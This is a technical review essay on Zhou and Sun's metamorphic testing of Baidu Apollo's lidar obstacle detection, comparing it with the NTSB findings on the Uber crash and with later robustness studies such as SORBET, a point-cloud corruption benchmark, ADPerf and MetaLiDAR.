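Zhou and Sun open their article with the Uber crash. They ask whether a car's software could misinterpret lidar data so badly that it fails to detect a pedestrian, and point out that Uber's car had the same type of lidar as Apollo. But they couldn't test Uber's software, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) didn't adopt its final report on the crash until November 2019, eight months after their article appeared.

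The NTSB's official report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes a different failure. Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the car hit her, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
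| 5.2 | Unknown object (lidar) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle (lidar) | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle (lidar) | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object (lidar) | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 1.5 | Unknown object (lidar) | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
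| 1.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The classification mattered because Uber's software stopped using an object's earlier positions whenever its type changed. Each time, it treated Herzberg as a new object with no known movement. When the type stayed the same for a moment, the software predicted that she would continue along the lane, as a vehicle or bicycle there usually does, rather than keep walking across the road.

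Better prediction could have prevented the crash. Based on the speeds and positions in the NTSB report, the car was about 48 metres from Herzberg when the lidar first classified her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase to 5 metres per second cubed. Within those limits, the car could have stopped in about 42 metres. At 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 22 metres remained, too short a distance to stop. The software then suppressed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do in an emergency, in case the alarm was false.

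Uber relied on the human operator to intervene in such cases, but she was looking down at her phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors. Uber's system reported no sensor failures, and the NTSB did not mention stray lidar points in its findings.

Apollo dropped obstacles from its list in Zhou and Sun's test, whereas Uber's car kept Herzberg on its list throughout. The car's unstable classification of her is closer to their results, because they counted each obstacle type separately, so a vehicle reclassified as unknown would count as a lost vehicle. But Uber's most damaging error came later, when the software predicted her path, and Zhou and Sun did not run Apollo's tracking or prediction.

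Apollo's tracker may also have handled a change of type better. According to Apollo's specification, it matches a new detection to an existing track by features such as location, direction, box size and number of points. The list doesn't include the obstacle's type, so a change of type alone would probably not have erased Herzberg's earlier positions.

A metamorphic test with a different rule could have looked for the fault in Uber's software. The tester would replay an object's recorded positions, change only its type in one frame, and check that the software did not conclude the object had stopped moving. Adding points to single lidar frames would not have revealed this fault.

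### The network that Baidu published

Zhou and Sun describe Apollo as software "controlling many autonomous vehicles on the road today", while the specification calls the supplied network a sample for experiments. Both could be accurate, because a company can run the same code with different network weights. According to Apollo's website, Baidu trains new models on its own computers and sends them to vehicles over the air. The cars Baidu operated in early 2018 may therefore have used a different network from the public one.

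The test results apply most directly to the public release and to cars built with it unchanged. They may also apply to Baidu's own cars. If the full-cloud setting let the added points through, the same code could pass them to any network, though they might not affect a better-trained one. In the quoted parts of its reply, Baidu doesn't claim that its own cars were unaffected.

Baidu has described the public software differently over the years. The release notes collected in Apollo's *Release 11.0* call version 3.0 "production ready" for low-speed driving in closed venues. The notes for versions 6.0 to 9.0 warn that all included models are for research only and discourage commercial use. The notes for 10.0 and 11.0 omit this warning and present version 11.0 as software for delivery vehicles, street sweepers and security patrols, where a fault in the public models would matter more than in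 a laboratory.

### More training

To follow Baidu's advice, an engineer would take a frame in which people had already marked the obstacles and add random points outside the ROI. The engineer would leave the markings unchanged and train the network to find the same obstacles despite the extra points.

Zhou and Sun suggest training the network on the follow-up frames that had revealed failures. All 483 came from the same morning's drive, and Baidu would have had to label the obstacles in them, because Zhou and Sun's test didn't require labels. Baidu could instead have trained the network to repeat its own answer for the unaltered frame, but then the network would also have learned to repeat any mistakes in that answer.

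Training of this kind may lower the violation rate, but it can't guarantee removing the fault. It reduces the network's average error on the training examples, which cover only a tiny share of the possible inputs. If 200,000 grid cells are available, there are more than 10⁴⁶ ways to put 10 points in different cells, before varying their heights and intensities.

A new test couldn't provide a guarantee either. If Baidu retrained the network and then found no violations in 1,000 pairs, the true rate could still be almost 0.4%. At ten frames per second, with new random points in every frame, that rate would cause about two violations per minute. The retrained network might also ignore isolated points spread over a wide area but still react to points from snow, which are concentrated near the sensor.

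### Removing points before detection

If the full-cloud setting is the cause, computing the cell features from ROI points only would completely stop off-road points from affecting detection this way, whether the tester added 10 or 10,000. The change could make Apollo less accurate, and Baidu would probably have to retrain the network on filtered frames. Filtering by ROI would not remove stray points above the road, such as snow in front of the car, but training on altered frames could help with those.

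Software can also remove stray points based on their arrangement. Autoware's documentation on preparing lidar data lists a filter that uses a map to remove points outside the lanes, and another for noise such as raindrops and small insects. Noise filters often delete points with too few neighbours. Such a filter would remove many of Zhou and Sun's added points, since most land in empty space.

However, the lidar points on a distant pedestrian are also far apart, so at 40 metres a filter that deleted every point without a neighbour within 10 centimetres would remove the pedestrian completely. Engineers therefore have to allow wider gaps at longer range, which lets more stray points through.

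### Later lidar detectors

The release notes for versions 3.0 to 11.0 don't mention stray lidar points or the full-cloud setting. However, Baidu introduced several new networks and made the advice in its reply easier to follow. Version 6.0 came with a service for training its new lidar detector. Version 9.0 added incremental training, which lets users improve Baidu's trained models for particular situations with a small amount of their own labelled data.

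| Apollo version | Change in the release notes |
|---|---|
| 5.0 and 5.5 | Upgraded perception network, not named |
| 6.0 | PointPillars added |
| 7.0 | Mask-Pillars added |
| 8.0 | CenterPoint added |
| 9.0 | CenterPoint replaces the original type of network, CNNSeg, as the default |
| 10.0 | Camera-only detection added |
| 11.0 | Better detection of kerbs, barriers and potholes |

Baidu released version 10.0 in December 2024, as Gopal (2024) reported. Version 11.0 is the latest in the notes.

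PointPillars divides the space around the car into vertical columns, or pillars. According to Apollo's *Lidar Perception*, the documentation for version 6.0, one part of the network computes features for each pillar from the points in it. These features form an image of the scene from above, which convolutional layers use to predict boxes and obstacle types. CNNSeg instead used eight fixed statistics per cell and grouped cells into obstacles.

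Baidu's implementation of PointPillars covers a larger area than the network Zhou and Sun tested. *Apollo 感知模块核心算法详解* ("Core Algorithms of Apollo's Perception Module Explained"), a Chinese overview of the perception code, lists pillars 0.32 metres wide and a square that reaches 74.88 metres from the sensor in each direction. If a tester spread 10 points evenly over a disc with a radius of 120 metres, about 5 on average would land in that square, compared with about 3 in the area the old network covered. Those points could affect the features, provided that Apollo passed off-road points to the detector.

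Mask-Pillars is a modified version of PointPillars. According to the Apollo 7.0 documentation, some obstacles return few points because they are distant or partly hidden, so Baidu added a component that strengthens the features of likely obstacles. On KITTI, a public set of street scans, this raised the average 3D detection score from 60.11 to 62.07. The score for cyclists rose from 59.95 to 63.87, but the score for pedestrians fell slightly, from 46.40 to 45.59. Baidu measured these scores on unaltered scans, so they don't show how either network responds to stray points.

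CenterPoint locates the centre of each object, then predicts the object's size, direction and speed. It still has sharp thresholds, such as a minimum score of 0.40 for pedestrians in the settings listed in the Chinese overview.

CenterPoint can also combine points from several successive frames, which could help or harm it in a test like Zhou and Sun's. Combining frames gives the detector more points on a pedestrian, so its score for the pedestrian may be further above the threshold. But a stray point that the lidar recorded only once would stay in the input for several frames, and any error it caused could last longer. A new test would have to try both adding stray points in a single frame and adding new ones in every frame.

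The tracker in the recent code keeps a lidar track for 0.3 seconds, or about three frames, after the obstacle disappears, so it can bridge short gaps but not one of half a second.

### Do off-road points still reach the detector?

Off-road points probably still reached the detector in at least some later versions, but the documentation is not conclusive. The version 6.0 description of PointPillars lists the point cloud as the model's only input and mentions no ROI filter. In the version 5.5 code reference, Apollo stores the frame's points separately from the list of ROI indices, so a detector could process every point without using the list.

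According to the Chinese overview, the recent code runs an ROI filter before detection. This would keep off-road points out only if the detector used the filter's output. The early-2018 specification also placed the filter before detection, but by default the network still used every point.

CNNSeg may still be in use. The documentation for version 6.0 calls PointPillars the main detection method, but the notes for version 9.0 describe CenterPoint as the replacement for CNNSeg. The default may have depended on the car's sensors, or one of the descriptions may be out of date. Apollo's *How to add a new lidar detector algorithm* lists PointPillars and a convolutional network as the two detectors supplied at that stage. The Chinese overview still includes CNNSeg, with the same eight cell features, in the recent code.

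No one appears to have published a rerun of Zhou and Sun's test on PointPillars, Mask-Pillars or CenterPoint in Apollo. The closest published test, in *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection*, included a later Apollo detector but shifted or removed existing points instead of adding new ones beside the road.

A rerun should be fairly easy, because since version 7.0 users have been able to switch lidar detectors by changing a configuration file. A tester could run CNNSeg and CenterPoint in the same release, on the same pairs of frames, and log which points each detector receives. If the added points reached both detectors but only CNNSeg lost obstacles, the newer network would probably explain the improvement. If the points reached neither detector, the filter would explain it.

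## How other researchers used, extended and questioned the test

Zhou and Sun tested one neural network on frames from a single morning's drive. Later researchers tried other detectors, changed the scans in other ways and examined more than the list of obstacles. Most of these experiments differ too much from the original test to bear on it directly.

### Five detectors and very small changes

Pham, Yang and Yang (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection and Its Impacts*, tested whether tiny errors in lidar data affect obstacle detection. They built a tool called SORBET and ran it on five detectors, including the one in Apollo 5.5. In 2025 they published a revised version of the study, *On the Robustness Evaluation of 3D Obstacle Detection Against Specifications*.

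SORBET moves existing points by up to two centimetres, deletes a few, or thins out the points on an obstacle as dark paint might, rather than adding stray ones. Pham and colleagues applied 15 such changes, one at a time, to 3,769 frames from KITTI, a set of street scans made with the same model of lidar as Baidu's. People had labelled the obstacles in these frames, so SORBET could match detections to real objects, which Zhou and Sun's count rule couldn't do.

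The table shows the percentage change in the number of detected obstacles compared with the unaltered frames. Pham and colleagues drew the shifts from three random distributions, and the table gives the largest of the three results.

| Detector | All points shifted | Only obstacle points shifted | One in 10,000 obstacle points deleted | 60% of obstacle points deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN | 17.5% | 10.8% | 0.1% | 23.5% |
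| PointPillar | 9.6% | 3.2% | 0% | 20.8% |
| Apollo 5.5 | 6.8% | 4.0% | 2.5% | 20.1% |
| Voxel RCNN | 6.4% | 4.5% | 0% | 15.0% |
| TED | 3.1% | 2.0% | 0% | 9.8% |

Apollo's network was unusually sensitive only to the deletion of single points. When all the points moved, the results of PointPillar, the type of network that Apollo added in version 6.0, changed more than those of Apollo 5.5. TED was the steadiest, which Pham and colleagues attribute to its use of extra depth information. The versions of TED and Voxel RCNN in the study also detect only cars, which are larger than pedestrians and so harder to miss.

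The percentages probably include obstacles that a detector newly detected as well as ones it newly missed. When SORBET added points to obstacles, Pham and colleagues saw detection improve slightly, yet they still list a change of 4.1% for Apollo.

The results of all five detectors changed more when every point moved than when only the points on labelled obstacles did. Pham and colleagues suspect that points outside an obstacle's box also affect whether a detector finds it, as Zhou and Sun's results suggest for Apollo. The evidence is indirect, because the other points include the road surface as well as walls and trees. The detectors' boxes also didn't match the labelled ones exactly, so a point outside the labelled box could still have been inside the detector's.

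Run-to-run variation may account for much of Apollo's sensitivity to deleted points. When SORBET deleted single points, the boxes around 12.5% of Apollo's obstacles moved by more than 10 centimetres, compared with 16% when it shifted every point. For PointRCNN, the shares were 0.1% and 19.1%. By the study's figures, labelled obstacles contain about 2% of a frame's points, or roughly 2,500. If SORBET applied the deletion rate of one in 10,000 literally, it deleted about one point in every four frames, or some 900 in total, yet 1,510 of Apollo's boxes moved.

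### Random points throughout the scan

*Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* (2022) is closer to Zhou and Sun's method. It tests eight detectors, none of them Apollo's, on KITTI scans with 25 kinds of corruption. The "background" corruption adds points at random positions throughout the scene, on or off the road, to imitate dust and other floating particles. It adds between 2.2% and 5% of the original number of points, or 2,200 to 5,000 in a frame of 100,000, while Zhou and Sun never added more than 1,000.

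Random background points lowered recall, the share of labelled cars that a detector finds, by 3.9 percentage points on average. PointRCNN again had the largest drop, at 8.7 points. CenterPoint, the type of network that later became Apollo's default, lost only 2.4 points. Simulated snow was far more harmful and lowered recall by 36 points on average.

A loss of 3.9 points sounds much smaller than Zhou and Sun's violation rate of 33.5%, but recall counts cars and the violation rate counts frames. Suppose a frame contains ten obstacles and each has a 4% chance of disappearing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one disappears is then

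1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 34%.

The close match is partly luck, because the experiments used different numbers of points and Zhou and Sun's count could leave out some losses. But it shows that a detector can find nearly all the cars and still lose something in a third of the frames.

In the benchmark, average precision fell by 3.3 points for cars but only 0.6 for pedestrians, which doesn't support the idea that stray points mainly threaten small objects. However, only four of the eight detectors were designed to detect pedestrians. Zhou and Sun also found the highest violation rate for cars, but that could be because there were more cars to miss. The number of cars doesn't explain the benchmark's result, because it scores each type against its own labelled objects.

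### Why random points can hide obstacles more easily than create them

Random points also seem to produce false detections in some networks. On clean scans, 46.0% of the boxes the benchmark's detectors reported didn't overlap any labelled object, and the share rose to 53.5% with background points. The benchmark calls these boxes "missed detections", but its formula counts reported boxes, so they are closer to false alarms, except for any around real objects that nobody had labelled.

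At the same time, the share of correct boxes fell from 43.8% to 37.0%. Losing a few per cent of the cars can't explain such a large drop, so the detectors must also have reported more boxes in the wrong places. But the detectors differed widely, and the share of boxes without a labelled object rose by 19 percentage points for VoTr-SSD and fell by 7 for PointRCNN.

In their study of laser attacks, Cao and colleagues placed 100 random patterns of points close to the car, and Apollo reported no false obstacles. Patterns they had optimized to deceive Apollo's network produced a false obstacle about 75% of the time. Random points seldom had the arrangement needed to do this.

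This result is compatible with obstacles disappearing in Zhou and Sun's test. An obstacle must pass every check in the segmentation stage to be detected, so it is harder to create one than to lose one.

Suppose there are three independent tests, and a random pattern has a one-in-five chance of passing each. It will become an obstacle in 0.2³ = 0.8% of cases. If a borderline pedestrian has a one-in-five chance of failing each test, Apollo will miss her in 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49% of cases. These probabilities are invented, but the same imbalance appears whenever an obstacle has to pass several tests.

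The two experiments also used different inputs. Cao and colleagues put a cluster of points on the road and looked for an obstacle there, while Zhou and Sun scattered points off the road and counted all the obstacles on it. A busy road may already contain several borderline obstacles, any of which could disappear from the count.

A hundred patterns are also too few to rule out occasional false obstacles. Even if none of 100 trials produces a false obstacle, the true rate could be almost 4%, higher than the 2.7% violation rate Zhou and Sun found with 10 points.

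### What retraining and filtering achieved

Baidu had suggested retraining the network on altered scans. In SORBET, Pham and colleagues measured the effects of such retraining on PointPillar, PointRCNN and Voxel RCNN, but not on Apollo's network. They kept each training set the same size and replaced two-thirds of its frames with altered ones.

Training on slightly shifted points made the detectors' results change slightly less when points shifted. The reported improvements range from 0.8% for PointRCNN to 10.6% for Voxel RCNN. They can't be percentage points, because Voxel RCNN's count had changed by only 6.4% before retraining. If they are relative reductions, retraining lowered that change to about 5.7%. The detectors performed almost the same on unaltered frames.

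Larger alterations involved a trade-off. After training on frames with 60% of the obstacle points missing, the detectors found 6.5% to 10.8% more obstacles in such frames but 4.4% to 5.1% fewer in ordinary ones. Pham and colleagues think this happened because the training set stayed the same size, so the networks learned from fewer normal-looking obstacles. An engineer could avoid this by adding the altered frames to the original set instead of replacing part of it, but training would take longer.

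Neither experiment trained a detector to ignore stray points off the road. That task may be easier than recognizing an obstacle with most of its points missing, because the obstacle looks the same with or without the stray points. It may be harder in one respect, though, because stray points can land in so many places.

The corruption benchmark tested two remedies, a general method of varying the training data and a filter that deletes isolated points before detection. It reports how far average precision for cars fell from its level on clean scans with no remedy.

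| | Random background points | Average of all 25 corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 3.25 | 11.01 |
| Varied training data | 3.08 | 10.85 |
| Filter | 2.36 | 13.60 |
| Both | 2.13 | 13.38 |

The filter removed about a quarter of the harm from background points but made car detection worse under almost every other corruption. When objects were only slightly rotated, the loss rose from 0.5 to 3.2 points. The filter evidently deleted useful lidar points too. For pedestrians, it reduced the average loss slightly, from 7.84 to 7.70 points, so it didn't remove pedestrians wholesale, as a cruder filter might.

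### From obstacle lists to driving

In *Metamorphic Fuzz Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Han and Zhou tested the car's behaviour rather than single frames. Zhou had co-written the original study. According to Pham and colleagues, the two added and removed stationary obstacles within stopping range and checked whether Apollo could react, to find collisions caused by bugs in its prediction and planning modules.

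This test changes both the input and the rule. Points off the road should not affect the obstacles Apollo reports, whereas an obstacle in the car's way should make it brake or steer. A collision is also a more serious result than a shorter list of obstacles, which might only mean that Apollo had merged two pedestrians into one.

But a collision doesn't always reveal a fault. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 14 metres to stop. If the tester makes an obstacle appear 10 metres ahead, the car can't stop in time even with perfect software. The tester therefore has to identify which collisions the car could have avoided.

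In SORBET, Pham and colleagues fed detection errors of the size they had measured into programs that predict where obstacles will go. In one test, they replaced an obstacle's position in a single frame with its position in the frame before, which is roughly what happens if a tracker bridges a one-frame gap. This moved the path predicted by Trajectron++, a widely used prediction program, by up to 9.77 metres in the worst 1% of cases.

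The typical effect is less clear, because the 2024 version of the study gives average shifts of about 1 to 1.8 metres for this test, while the 2025 version gives an average below 0.16 metres for every pattern of errors. In a separate simulation, Apollo sometimes made a brief, unnecessary stop after large position errors but kept to its planned path.

### Detection that comes too late

*ADPerf* (Pham, Costa and colleagues, 2025) used added points to test how fast a detector works rather than how many obstacles it finds. A lidar that produces ten frames per second leaves 100 milliseconds to process each one. If the software takes longer, it skips frames, and an obstacle in a skipped frame is missed for that moment even if the network would have detected it.

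ADPerf, their tool, places its points right next to obstacles. For an obstacle with *N* points and a width of *w*, it adds

*N* × *d* / *w*

points in a strip of width *d* along one side, where *d* is 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 metres. A car 1.73 metres wide with 698 points gets 40 extra points if *d* is 0.1 metres. ADPerf scatters them around points that are already in the strip, so they look more like sensor noise than Zhou and Sun's points, which could appear anywhere off the road.

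The extra points are meant to make the detector propose more candidate obstacles. It then compares the candidates with one another to remove duplicates, which can take up to *K*(*K* − 1)/2 comparisons for *K* candidates. Going from 100 candidates to 110 raises the maximum from 4,950 comparisons to 5,995, or by 21%.

Pham and colleagues tested the types of network used in Apollo and Autoware on nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings. The added points raised the average processing time by up to 6.2 milliseconds for PointPillars and 3.9 for CenterPoint. The effects were statistically small, and points within 10 centimetres of an obstacle made no significant difference. But even a small delay can matter if the software is already slow, and on their computer lidar detection in Apollo 7.0 took 116 milliseconds per frame on average.

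Adding whole vehicles slowed CenterPoint more, by 11.5 milliseconds. When Pham and colleagues added four vehicles beside a simulated car running Autoware, the share of frames that took over 100 milliseconds rose from 13.8% to 23%. The car's tracker lost some obstacles for more than a second and then treated them as new ones with no known movement, much as Uber's software had discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions. The car stopped, kept replanning its route and never made its planned lane change, although it had room.

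Processing times vary between runs even on identical input. Pham and colleagues therefore ran each ADPerf test five times and compared the whole distribution of times with and without the changes, instead of using a pass-or-fail rule like Zhou and Sun's.

### Objections to unrealistic changes

In the 2025 version of the SORBET study, Pham and colleagues object that many robustness tests alter lidar scans in ways not clearly connected to a real cause. They say researchers often don't explain how they chose the size of a change, and many of the changes are much larger than the errors of a working sensor. They are criticizing benchmarks of corrupted scans, including the one with random background points, not Zhou and Sun in particular.

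It applies in part to their test, because 10, 100 and 1,000 are round numbers rather than measured rates, and some of the points were in places where the sensor could hardly have recorded any.

SORBET takes the size of each change from sensor manuals, which give distance errors of 2 to 10 centimetres. Pham and colleagues used the smallest value, so an exaggerated test can't explain a detector's failure at that size.

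Pham and colleagues cite a rate from the manuals of one false point in 10,000, which would mean about 10 in a frame of 100,000. This lends some support to Zhou and Sun's smallest series, though the rate may differ between sensors and doesn't show where the false points appear. SORBET imitates these errors by deleting points, even though false points are extra ones, so it doesn't test what adding 10 points would do.

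The corruption benchmark's researchers checked how realistic some of its changes were. They trained one program to recognize real snow in lidar scans and another to recognize real fog. The programs then distinguished simulated bad-weather scans from clear ones with accuracies of 97.1% and 92.6%, which suggests that the simulations resembled real weather. The researchers describe no such check for the benchmark's random background points.

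*MetaLiDAR* (2024) keeps the metamorphic approach but changes whole objects instead of adding scattered points, to make the altered scans look natural. Its three metamorphic relations apply to individual objects, so the test result no longer depends on the total number of detections. In tests of five lidar detectors, it found 181,547 inconsistent results, and retraining on the altered scans made the detectors more robust.

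That total can't be compared with Zhou and Sun's 483 violations, because each of their violations is a pair of frames, while a test of individual objects can produce several inconsistencies in one frame. The total also grows with the number of scans, changes and detectors. A violation rate would be more informative, but only if the tests used similar inputs.

Natural-looking changes make a failure more relevant to driving, but they also make the rule for the correct output harder to state. If a tool moves a car to another lane, the correct list of obstacles changes, and the tool has to compute the new list. Zhou and Sun's off-road points looked less natural but left the correct list unchanged.

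### How recent papers retell the study

In *Diverse Sequential Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving* (November 2025), Liu, Luu and colleagues call the Apollo study one of the early successes of metamorphic testing for autonomous vehicles. Their co-author Tsong Yueh Chen helped introduce the method in 1998. They write that Zhou and Sun found "previously unknown bugs" in Apollo's object detection and reported them eight days before the fatal Uber crash.

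The summary gets the dates right but leaves out the study's limits, including the missing control runs, the count rule and the unrealistic positions of the points. It also describes the problem as bugs, although Baidu may have given the network off-road points on purpose. Placing the report next to the crash may lead readers to connect the two, even though Uber's car had detected Herzberg.

Liu and colleagues' own results concern networks that steer using camera images, and don't rely on these details. They added 75 metamorphic relations, many of which compare two altered versions of a scene, such as light and heavy rain. Their violation rates depend strongly on the chosen tolerance threshold. For one network, the average rate fell from 22.0% to 0.4% when they raised the threshold from 0.02 to 0.2. Zhou and Sun's rule needed no such threshold, an advantage the summary also omits.

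The SORBET preprint says only that Zhou and Sun tested Apollo by adding points outside the ROI, and doesn't repeat their violation rates or interpretation. *ADPerf* goes further and cites the study as evidence that lidar obstacle detection in general is sensitive to random points outside the ROI, though Zhou and Sun had shown this only for one version of Apollo. The corruption benchmark provides broader evidence that random points can harm detection, but it didn't restrict those points to areas off the road.
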